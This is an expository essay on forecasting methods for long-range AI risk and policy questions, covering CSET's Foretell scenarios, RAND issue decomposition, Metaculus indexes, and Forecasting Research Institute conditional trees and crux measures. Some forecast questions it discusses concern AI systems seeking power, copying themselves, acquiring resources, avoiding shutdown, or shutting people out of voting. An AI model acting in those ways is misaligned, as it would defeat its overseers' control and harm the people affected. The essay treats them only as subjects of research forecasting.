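A more recent experiment did use future events, with AI systems as the forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from an automatically written set and had an AI system break each into three to five sub-questions. A second system, GPT-5, researched and forecast the sub-questions. A third, Gemini 3 Pro, answered the main questions with and without this material. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 without the material to 0.132 with it.

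The improvement is small and could be due to chance. The 95 per cent intervals for the two scores overlap, and the sub-question version scored better in 94.4 per cent of repeated resamplings of the questions. The sub-questions also brought in extra research, most of it done two days after the original research, so the benefit may have come from more and fresher information. The forecasts with sub-questions were better calibrated, but slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

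The experiment also used sub-questions that only had to be informative, rather than steps in a chain. Gemini 3 Pro could weigh them in any way instead of multiplying their probabilities. This avoids the main problem Yudkowsky describes, so the result provides little evidence about estimates like Carlsmith's.

All the questions also resolved by the end of 2025, about ten weeks after the research. A typical one asked whether the US drug regulator would approve a certain eye treatment by 31 December. The first four steps of the audit chain are somewhat similar, since each depends on what identifiable organisations do. But they run to 2030 or later, and forecasts become less accurate over several years, as Scoblic and Tetlock warn. Neither study has a counterpart to the fifth step, because that step, like the audit claim itself, can never be scored.

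The stronger reason to break up a strategic argument is that it shows where people disagree. On the three-premise version, Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that the relevant AI systems would arrive by 2070, and Soares gave 85. They gave 35 and 95 per cent to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and 20 and 95 per cent to the claim that the deployed systems would then cause an existential catastrophe. The first difference would change the final answer by a factor of only 1.3, and the last by nearly 5. They could agree about when powerful AI will arrive and still be far apart on the risk, so they would learn more from questions about how governments and companies respond when a deployed system does serious harm than from questions about timing.

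## Breaking scenarios into drivers and measurable signals

With a chain like the one for audits, analysts start from a single argument and ask whether each step will hold. They can also break up a long-range question by starting from several possible futures and asking which of them the world is moving towards. For each future, they list the trends that would probably lead to it, then look for something they can measure within a year or two that would show whether each trend is under way.

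### Foretell's three futures

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, tried this in 2020 on Foretell, which then had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students. It wanted to know what the landscape for technology and security policy would look like in 2025, and chose two uncertainties: whether tension between the United States and China would rise or fall, and whether the American AI industry would boom or decline. These make four combinations, and CSET wrote scenarios for three of them:

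- *Tense Economic-Security Balance*: tension rises and the AI industry booms. Economic and security goals keep conflicting, and the Defense Department and the AI industry are deeply divided.
- *Virtually Integrated*: tension falls and the AI industry booms, with the help of remote work and global workforces.
- *Domestic & Securitized*: tension rises, the economy weakens, and the AI industry relies more on defence funding.

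CSET left out the combination of falling tension and a declining industry because, after consulting experts, it thought this unlikely. That simplified the exercise but meant no forecast could count as evidence for that scenario.

The three scenarios call for different policies, for example on export controls and immigration, so a government would want to know which is becoming more likely.

CSET then broke each scenario into *predictors*, the near-term trends that would lead to it. Nobody can directly measure a predictor such as rising tension, so CSET gave each predictor one or more *metrics*. For tension, it used trade between the two countries, O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) for Chinese nationals, unfavourable public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Forecasters saw the past values of each metric and predicted future ones.

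### Trend departures

A forecast that trade will reach $505 billion means little without knowing what to expect. CSET therefore compared each forecast with a projection, which an algorithm calculated from past data alone. The *trend departure* is the gap between the two, divided by the width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval:

trend departure = (forecast − projection) / width of the interval

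Dividing by the width puts steady and volatile metrics on the same scale. For trade in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9 in the direction of less trade. In 2019, actual trade was $109 billion below its projection. That gap was smaller in dollars, but the interval was only $71 billion wide, so the departure was larger, at 1.5.

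The other three tension metrics had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four was 0.6. CSET notes that giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth would raise the average to 0.8. The results for all five predictors were as follows.

| Predictor | Departure | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US-China tension | 0.6 | Tense, Domestic | Virtually Integrated |
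| More Defense Department investment in AI research | 0.2 | Tense, Domestic | Virtually Integrated |
| More commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Tense, Virtually Integrated | Domestic |
| Less migration of skilled workers | 0.3 | Domestic | Virtually Integrated |
| More remote technology work | 5.2 | Virtually Integrated | Domestic |

CSET concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were in a close contest and that the world was moving away from Virtually Integrated. But the largest departure by far, for remote work, favours Virtually Integrated. Adding up the departures for each scenario, and subtracting those for predictors that count against it, puts Virtually Integrated first at 4.3, Tense Economic-Security Balance second at 1.0, and Domestic & Securitized last at −4.3.

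CSET chose not to calculate such totals. It argued that with so few metrics, a second round of averaging would magnify any mistakes in choosing and weighting them. That seems right, since the 5.2 came from a single metric, remote jobs for software engineers, during a pandemic. But counting the predictors that support each scenario is also a kind of weighting, because it gives a departure of 5.2 the same weight as one of 0.2.

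A large departure can also be weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, the growth of remote work supports Virtually Integrated only to the extent that it was more likely in that scenario than in the others. The pandemic would have sent software engineers home in all three scenarios, so the likelihood ratio may have been close to 1 despite the size of the surprise.

### The check on 16 metrics

CSET later checked the first 16 of these metric questions to resolve. It measured the errors of the crowd's mean forecast and the projection, again as a share of the interval's width. For trade in 2020, the crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, the projection was $635 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The interval was $151 billion wide, so the crowd's error was 0.3 and the projection's was 0.5.

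Across all 16 metrics, the crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with 0.55 or 0.56 for the projection (CSET gives both figures). The crowd did better on eight metrics and the projection on three. CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

CSET admits that some questions stayed open during part of the period being forecast. For example, someone forecasting 2020 trade late that year could have looked up the figures for the first few months. CSET recalculated the result using earlier forecasts for the questions where this risk seemed highest, and found no material difference. It also planned to close future questions before the forecast period began. However, the sample was small, and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. The projection may also have been unusually easy to beat, since an extrapolation from earlier years could not account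 for the pandemic.

One of the crowd's mistakes affects the conclusion about the scenarios. Forecasters expected Defense Department spending on AI contracts and grants to be well above the projection, but it was below. Rising defence investment was one of the predictors that had counted in favour of both leading scenarios and against Virtually Integrated.

The check also tested only the forecasts of the metrics, not whether the metrics were good evidence about the scenarios. That is hard to settle even now that 2025 has passed. CSET had no resolution criteria for the scenarios, which it described as complex and not directly observable, so deciding which of them came closest would take another judgement.

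### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Foretell became INFER, a programme at the University of Maryland, and in February 2024 INFER announced that it had become the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). By then its staff used a more general method from Cultivate Labs, the company that built the platform. *Issue Decomposition* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2022) describes the method. Analysts start with a strategic question and identify the *drivers* that directly influence the answer. They divide broad drivers into sub-drivers, then choose *signals*, the specific events or metrics that show how each driver is changing. Forecasters answer questions about the signals. Analysts and subject experts then combine the forecasts into a dashboard, a report or an index, a stage called recomposition.

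INFER used this method to ask whether the United States would keep its competitive advantage in AI. It took six drivers from a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence:

- national strategies
- talent
- innovation
- protection of intellectual property and technology
- microelectronics
- associated technologies such as quantum computing

Borrowing a list from an expert commission saves time and gives the questions some authority. But anything the commission overlooked will probably be missing from the forecasts.

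Unlike Foretell's method, issue decomposition doesn't need a set of scenarios. In an example from RAND, the issue is how to position NATO forces in Poland. Analysts turn this into the question of whether Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027, and then ask how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after fighting in Ukraine ends.

In May 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's stated aim was to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). Its platform has since shut down. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, 298 of which were scored. The archive describes the whole programme as over, but RAND writes that only the platform, which it ran from 2024 to 2026, has ended, and that the initiative still advises researchers and officials, partly by drawing on commercial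 forecasting platforms. RAND gives no reason for the closure in either place.

The archive preserves the forecasters' rankings and the history of the crowd's forecast on each scored question. Researchers could use it to study the crowd's accuracy, but they would need other records to find out whether the forecasts improved anyone's answer to the strategic questions.

Good forecasts are becoming easier to get. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. If that holds up, the hard part will be choosing the questions and deciding what the combined answers mean.

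### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

In August 2026, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus published a method called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It combines scenario planning with issue decomposition in five stages.

1. **Scoping.** The team and the people who will use its work agree on the topic, the objectives and the timeline.
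2. **Decomposition.** Subject experts develop scenarios and break them into drivers, sub-drivers and signals. The team turns the signals into questions that can resolve, and selects among them by value of information, a measure of how much an answer would be expected to change someone's beliefs.
3. **Mapping.** The team arranges the questions under their signals and drivers and decides which have priority.
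4. **Reintegration and tracking.** As forecasts change, the team uses the new probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to update the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way, or against an important assumption, the team re-examines its analysis.
5. **Resolution and repetition.** The team briefs policymakers on the updated scenarios, ideally in time for their regular planning, and the process starts again.

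The fourth stage revises the scenarios themselves, whereas Foretell's calculations could only make one look more likely than another. Suppose a team had written a scenario in which AI companies accept outside auditors only when a law forces them to. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies voluntarily agreed to external auditors, would be a reason to rewrite that scenario and perhaps others that relied on the same assumption.

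A team that rewrites its scenarios after every surprise never has to admit that one of them was wrong. Keeping dated copies of the earlier versions would make it harder for the team to forget what it used to expect.

Agachi and her colleagues present the method as exploratory. Other RAND researchers are similarly modest about what forecasting adds. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends it to intelligence analysts as a complement to scenario planning and other established techniques, not a replacement.

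### Metaculus's indexes

Integrated Strategic Forecasting leaves people to judge what a set of forecasts means as a whole. Metaculus also offers indexes, which combine forecasts more mechanically. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) introduced them as scores from −100 to 100 for questions too vague to forecast directly. The person or group creating an index chooses the component questions, gives each a weight, and decides whether a yes should raise or lower the score. The index is the weighted average of the components, and it changes as their forecasts change.

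The first was an index of readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A preliminary version came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030, and each proposed three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. After debating the proposals, they each distributed ten points among them, which left eight questions. The two that tied for the highest weight were about a public list of AI safety incidents and about legislation requiring transparency, third-party audits and compliance with companies' own plans for managing risk.

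This is much quicker than asking people how every answer would change their estimate of a distant outcome. An author doesn't need a strict definition of readiness. Hickman allows the weights to be "vibes-based" or to come from a measure such as value of information, and hopes readers will disagree with the weights.

The weights matter a great deal, as a small invented index of whether audits are working can show. It contains two questions:

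- the restriction question, where a yes counts in favour of audits
- the *accident question*, which asks whether an AI system causes at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2030, and where a yes counts against audits

Suppose a question scores 100 if the good answer is certain, −100 if the bad answer is certain, and 0 if the two are equally likely. In the running example, the restriction question has a 0.30 chance of a yes (0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.20), so it scores −40. If the accident question has a 0.05 chance of a yes, it scores 90. With equal weights the index is 25, but if the restriction question has three times the weight of the accident question, the index is −7.5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the first index suggests that audits are working and the second suggests that they aren't.

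More seriously, opposite evidence can produce the same score. With equal weights, the final index is 0 if a developer restricts a model because of an audit and a deadly accident happens. It is also 0 if neither happens. Suppose the accident has a 0.05 chance whether or not the audit claim is true, and is unrelated to the restriction question. Then only the restriction question bears on the claim, whose probability should rise to 0.60 in the first case and fall to about 0.31 in the second, as before. The accident question should have no weight, though a workshop could easily give it the most points because a thousand deaths would be terrible.

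Averaging also lets a good result on one question offset a bad result on another. That is reasonable if the components are substitutes, but not if readiness requires both a public list of incidents and an audit law. A component about legislation raises the index when lawmakers pass an audit law, even if the audits don't work.

The component forecasts can be scored for accuracy once their questions resolve, but a readiness score of 30 can't, because no outcome would show that it should have been 50. An index is therefore more useful for noticing a change and then checking which components caused it.

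### What chains and scenarios each miss

The fifth step of the audit chain assumes that much of the danger comes from audited developers. Whether this is true depends on the structure of the whole industry, which is easy to overlook when the other steps are about access, findings and responses. Someone who starts from scenarios is more likely to ask what happens if the most capable models come from developers the audit law doesn't cover.

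Combining this uncertainty with firm or lax enforcement of the law gives four futures. Suppose there is a 0.60 chance that the most capable models still come from audited developers, and that enforcement is equally likely to be firm or lax either way. The table shows an illustrative probability for the audit claim in each future.

| | Firm enforcement | Lax enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Audited developers keep the lead | 0.75 | 0.25 |
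| Other developers take the lead | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The average of these figures, weighted by the probability of each future, is 0.40, the usual starting value. Suppose that by 2028 several of the best models come from companies outside the American market, and the chance that audited developers keep the lead falls to 0.30. The probability of the audit claim then falls to 0.325, even though every audit may have gone well. Someone who watched only the first four steps of the chain would miss this change.

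This calculation works only if the futures cover every possibility and don't overlap. CSET's three scenarios don't cover every possibility, because they omit one combination and include details, such as the growth of remote work, that might not occur.

Scenarios are weaker tests of cause and effect. Forecasts can show which of the four futures is becoming more likely, but the 0.75 for the most favourable one is still a judgement that audits work when conditions suit them. Evidence about which companies lead the industry can't test that judgement. The chain comes closer to testing it, because it covers whether auditors get access, find serious problems and cause developers to act.

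The two methods also tend to produce opposite errors. Adding steps to a chain often leads people to underestimate its probability, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives, while adding detail to a scenario can make it feel more plausible even though each detail makes it less probable. Some uncertainties matter in both methods. Firm enforcement, for example, affects three steps of the audit chain and separates the two columns of the table, so it is a good subject for a near-term question with either method.

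## Finding crux questions and measuring how much they would tell

Breaking up the audit claim, by chain or by scenario, yields far more questions than anyone can follow closely. Each of the five steps could yield several, and the assumptions about which companies will lead the industry could yield more. Someone testing the claim needs the few questions whose answers would change their mind the most. To find such questions, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers ran the 2022 tournament, collects candidate questions through interviews, then uses people's own probabilities to calculate how much they expect to learn from each answer.

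### Building a tree in an hour

The Institute calls its method *conditional trees*. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

The interviewer began by asking how likely the person thought extinction was, without discussing the reasons. The person then listed events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best event, or a combination of events, added detail, and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. This event became the first *node* of the tree. The interviewer repeated the exercise for a later date,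 usually 2050, assuming the first event had happened, and then for 2070. People who expected very fast progress chose earlier dates.

An interview about the audit claim could work the same way. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.40 might say they would raise it to 0.45 if auditors had access to developers' internal records by 2028, and to 0.65 if a developer then withdrew a model by 2030 because of an audit.

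Interviewees could describe their events loosely. One interviewee imagined AI excluding large numbers of people from some important part of life, as a government blacklist might. A separate team turned this into a question whose answer would be yes if any of several things happened by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The team produced 75 questions in all.

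Many of the specialists said the format made them think in new ways. But they were not a typical group. The researchers found them through recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent. They also had an incentive to look for striking answers, since anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

### Value of information

To compare 75 questions, the researchers needed a measure that covers both how far an answer would move someone and how likely that answer is. They used the *value of information*, or VOI:

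VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U given not c), P(U))

KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p:

KL(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of information (VOI) of a crux question c is the improvement in log score on the larger question U that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to c. If an answer moves their probability for U from p to q, the improvement from that answer is how much better they now expect to score by reporting q instead of p. VOI is zero if neither answer would change their probability for U.

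A forecaster has to supply only three numbers: P(U), P(c) and P(U given c). The remaining one follows from them, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average out to the starting probability:

P(U given not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U given c)) / (1 − P(c))

VOI is hard to interpret by itself, and it is always small for people who are already nearly sure about U. Someone who gives U a probability of 0.1 per cent can't also expect a better than one-in-ten chance of going above 1 per cent, or their present estimate would already be higher. The researchers therefore divide VOI by the most that the person could possibly learn, which is what they would gain from being told whether U happens:

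maximum VOI = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The result is the *percent of maximum*, or POM. A POM of 5 per cent means the person expects the answer to remove a twentieth of their uncertainty about U.

The word "expects" matters here because a single answer can leave someone less certain than before. For example, someone whose probability estimate rises from 8 to 30 per cent after a deadly accident has learned a lot but is now much less sure what will happen.

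### The same two questions, measured on the risk and on the audit claim

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives U a probability of 8 per cent. They would lower it to 6 per cent if the restriction question resolved yes, which has a 0.30 chance. By the formula above, a no would raise it to 8.9 per cent. The divergence is 0.0030 for a yes and 0.0005 for a no, so the VOI is about 0.0012. The maximum VOI for someone at 8 per cent is 0.279, so the POM is 0.44 per cent.

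The accident question has only a 5 per cent chance of a yes, but a yes would raise this person's estimate of U to 30 per cent, while a no would lower it to 6.8 per cent. The VOI is 0.011 and the POM is 4.0 per cent, about nine times as high as for the restriction question.

The formulas also work with the audit claim, H, in place of U. As before, a yes to the restriction question raises the probability of H from 0.40 to 0.60, and a no lowers it to 0.31. Neither answer to the accident question changes it.

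| | Restriction question | Accident question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of U after a yes | 6% | 30% |
| Probability of U after a no | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| **POM on U** | **0.44%** | **4.0%** |
| Probability of H after a yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of H after a no | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| **POM on H** | **5.3%** | **0%** |

The ranking reverses, so a team that chose its questions by POM on U would keep the accident question and might well drop the restriction question. By 2030 it would know more about how dangerous AI is, but nothing new about whether audits help.

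The zero depends on the accident being equally likely whether or not the audit claim is true, and some people will dispute that. Suppose someone thinks a deadly accident has a 0.04 chance if the claim is true and 0.06 if it is false. The POM on H is still only about 0.15 per cent, because the accident is unlikely and the two probabilities are close.

The restriction question does poorly on U partly because its answer is ambiguous evidence about the risk. A model's withdrawal would suggest that audits work, which is reassuring, but also that a developer built something alarming enough to withdraw. Conditional forecasts of U combine these two effects, which largely cancel out here.

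Even 5.3 per cent is modest. A question with a 0.9 chance of a yes if the audit claim is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false would have a POM on H of about 53 per cent, but it is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would make such a question. A dozen questions as informative as the restriction question, and unrelated to one another, would typically move someone's probability for the claim from 0.40 to only about 0.82 if the claim is true, or to about 0.11 if it is false.

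McCaslin and her colleagues measured how informative each of their questions was about the probability of extinction, which suited a study of the level of risk. Anyone who uses their list to test a claim about a policy needs to rate the questions again for that claim.

### How the interview questions scored

Full ratings take about 20 minutes per question, so the researchers first filtered the 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five colleagues who knew the specialists' views well ranked the questions as they thought the specialists would. The researchers mainly kept questions that did well with either group, plus two chosen at random from the bottom half. The same eight superforecasters then gave full ratings, and 11 specialists each rated three or six questions.

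The superforecasters also rated ten AI questions that were popular on Metaculus and Manifold, another public forecasting platform. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

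Some of the ratings, as average POM on extinction, were as follows.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the response has not reduced the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, their savings, free movement or other basics | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
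| Experts think small groups will be able to make a pathogen that threatens human extinction | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Nobody has built a highly capable AI that experts consider safely aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (a popular platform question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The interview questions resolving by 2030 were "nine times as informative" as the platform questions, but they averaged only 1.2 per cent with the superforecasters, so both averages were very small. The comparison also favours the interview questions, because most had passed a filter for informativeness, while the platform questions were chosen for their number of users. People forecast what interests them, and two of the popular questions, about chess and AI-made films, scored 0.00 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a deliberate search should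 do better than choosing by popularity. Their result is still a useful warning to anyone planning to test a strategy with a platform's existing questions.

The two highest scores each depend heavily on one person's answers. For the question about shutting people out of voting and savings, one superforecaster's POM was 25 per cent. This person gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened, so half of the extinction risk they saw came from scenarios that included the event. The other seven had an average POM of about 0.5 per cent. Without the outlier, the interview questions for 2030 would average about 0.8 per cent instead of 1.2, still roughly six times the average for the platform questions.

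The researchers kept the outlier because an unusual opinion among eight people might represent a real faction in a larger group. That is reasonable, but eight people are too few to show whether it does. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, so the order of the table should not be taken too seriously.

The filter predicted the later ratings poorly. It eliminated the question about a million deaths, which got the highest score when the researchers added it back in a later survey. This may be partly because the filter ranked questions by the superforecasters' median, which doesn't reflect a single strong opinion, while the final scores are means. The stand-ins did worse. They tended to rank the 2030 questions higher when the actual specialists ranked them lower. A question picked at random from the bottom half, about AI systems buying goods and services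 on their own, came second among the specialists' 2030 questions. So some of the discarded questions were probably better than some of those that were kept.

The specialists, who were the people most worried about AI, apparently expected to learn little by 2030 that would change their minds. They rated the 2030 questions at 0.63 per cent on average and the later ones at 5.9 per cent, and the difference remained when the researchers left out any one question or person. Superforecasters rated the two sets about equally.

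All of this took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers. The researchers suggest that most projects write only one or two questions per interview.

### Combining several answers

Adding up the POM of several questions would usually overstate what people learn from them together, because their answers overlap. If a developer restricts a model because of an audit, its audit report probably also describes serious problems, so someone who knows one of these facts learns little from the other.

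To build a proper tree, seven of the superforecasters considered four of the highest-rated questions, which were those about the pathogen, shutting people out, a million deaths, and a power-seeking system. They estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and the probability of extinction given each combination. The average probability of extinction was 0.94 per cent. It rose to 6.2 per cent if the answers to the pathogen question and the question about a million deaths were both yes, and to about 10 per cent if all four answers were yes. It fell to about 0.3 per cent if all four were no.

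In July 2023, these forecasters had put the probability of extinction at only 0.25 per cent on average. By the time of this survey in early 2024, one of them had gone from 1 to 4.2 per cent and another from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, although none of the questions had resolved. Either something happened that the questions did not cover, or thinking through the combinations changed their minds. In both cases, a person's stated cruxes do not include everything that changes their forecast.

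### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

Because cruxes differ from person to person, the Institute also looked for questions that mattered to both sides of the debate. It ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Twenty-two people took part in April and May 2023. Half were sceptics about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and the rest were specialists who were concerned about it.

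The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate did not cause all of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

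The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material, debated online and held one-to-one calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's case well. This makes it harder to believe that the sceptics in this project never properly engaged with the arguments, as some readers had suspected of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

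The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes per question on 33 of them and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. Most of the questions resolve by 2030.

Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question, with a median POM of 1.15 per cent, was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent or more. The concerned group's question, with a median POM of 2.43 per cent, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. The answer to that question would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate at all. Questions like these score well because people trust their peers to notice important evidence, but the questions do not show what that evidence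 would be.

After that, sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technology and about AI systems interfering in elections or seeking power. The concerned group learned most from questions about alignment research, dangerous AI capabilities and war between major powers. Six questions, including whether the American economy would grow by 4 per cent a year, had no value for the median person in either camp.

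Another of the six questions, close to the audit claim, was whether the US government would by 2030 require AI systems to be tested before release. The median concerned participant gave this an 80 per cent chance and the median sceptic 10 per cent, but neither would have changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it happened. They may still have thought testing was useful, since a testing law can also be a sign that AI has become more dangerous.

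### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person's beliefs. To find questions that would bring two people closer together, Rosenberg and colleagues used the *value of discrimination*, or VOD. They measure disagreement by asking what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's view, if the other is right. With a and b as the two people's probabilities for U:

disagreement = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

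VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect once the question has resolved:

VOD = disagreement now − [P(c) × disagreement if c + P(not c) × disagreement if not c]

P(c) is a compromise between their two forecasts of the question, found by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. VOD is positive if they expect to disagree less once the question resolves, and negative if they expect to disagree more. Dividing VOD by their current disagreement gives the share of that disagreement the question would remove.

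The audit claim shows why this share is often small. Suppose the sceptic gives the claim a probability of 0.10, the supporter gives it 0.70, and they agree completely about how to interpret the restriction question. If the answer is yes, their probabilities rise to 0.20 and 0.84, and the gap widens from 60 points to 64. If the answer is no, their probabilities fall to 0.07 and 0.62, and the gap narrows to about 55. Their compromise probability of a yes is 0.29, so the expected gap is 57.3 points, and the question is expected to remove only 4.5 per cent of the disagreement.

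Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so the odds move in the same direction. The supporter's odds are 21 times the sceptic's both before and after the question resolves. A question can therefore inform both people without bringing them much closer.

Two people converge most when they disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about how it would change the risk. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40 per cent. Both think catastrophe is about 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44 per cent. Once they learn whether the growth has happened, about 99 per cent of their disagreement disappears.

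Unlike Alice and Bob, the actual participants disagreed about both how likely an event was and what it would mean. One of the best questions for bringing the camps together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent. If a group did reach that conclusion, the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the median sceptic at 1 per cent. If none did, the figures would be about 23 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

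The researchers expected the METR question to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent. More than 20 points would remain between them however the question resolved.

### Poor questions, or a disagreement that near-term facts don't reach

Perhaps the participants just didn't find the right questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for better ones and invited readers to suggest them. But it also argued that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because if one existed they would already disagree less. That holds for people who agree about how likely the event is, but Alice and Bob, who don't, are 39 points apart and have a nearly perfect crux. So a much better question for the two camps is possible in principle, but they would have to give the event different probabilities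 and interpret it in the same way.

Wording clearly affected some of the scores. Both camps cared about whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down, but the median person in each camp would have learned nothing from two of the questions on this subject. One required four peer-reviewed examples of the behaviour, which some participants thought would be easy to produce whether or not AI was dangerous. The METR question was on a similar subject but used a more demanding test, and it scored much higher.

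The answers could also be unstable. One question was whether AI would cause two separate disasters with increasing numbers of deaths. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have put the risk of catastrophe at 37 per cent if this happened and 23 per cent if it didn't. In the hour-long version, the figures were 17 and 23 per cent, so this kind of event now lowered the estimated risk instead of raising it. With more time, people may have realised that such disasters could push governments to act. The change could also be noise, since there were only 11 people in each camp.

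A question can have a low median POM and still be informative for some people. At least half of the concerned group had a question with a POM of 5.3 per cent or more, and at least half of the sceptics had one with 9.5 per cent or more, but it was not the same question for everyone.

The expected convergence also depends on whose forecasts of the near-term events are right. A sceptic who gives the METR question a 1 per cent chance of resolving yes expects to learn little from it. If the concerned group's forecast of 25 per cent is right, the median sceptic has a one-in-four chance of having to raise their estimate tenfold.

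Even a tenfold rise would take the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe only to 1 per cent, which is the best evidence that better wording would not be enough. If AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, the median sceptic would still put the risk at just 1.3 per cent. In the conditional-trees study, whose eight superforecasters had all taken part in this collaboration too, bad answers to all four questions raised their average estimate to about 10 per cent. That is well below the 16.8 per cent that the specialists gave without any bad news, and two of the four answers would not be known until 2050.

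Much of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Both camps thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The camps gave surprisingly similar odds that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being within the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and were wary of long theoretical arguments. The concerned group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show whether the usual slow pace of change or those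 extinctions are the better comparison for AI.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but the deeper disagreement seems to matter more in the dispute over the level of risk. Better questions might close 10 or 15 per cent of the gap instead of 5, but they seem unlikely to close most of it by 2030.

This doesn't show that near-term evidence would be equally uninformative about the audit claim. Rosenberg and colleagues measured every question against the probability of catastrophe, and did not ask how much any policy would reduce it. The median participants put the chance of required testing at 80 and 10 per cent, so they disagreed sharply about what governments would do. They might have agreed, or disagreed just as sharply, about whether the tests would find anything and whether developers would act on the results. Much of that can be observed within a few years, and people can disagree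 about it even if they agree about the year 2450.

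## Writing resolvable questions on compute, policy and lab behaviour

The restriction question is whether, by the end of 2030, a developer will delay, restrict or withdraw a frontier model and cite a legally required audit. Two judges could easily disagree if a developer postponed a release by four days, or blamed "regulatory review" without mentioning an audit. A question is ready for forecasters when two judges working separately would resolve it the same way in almost any situation.

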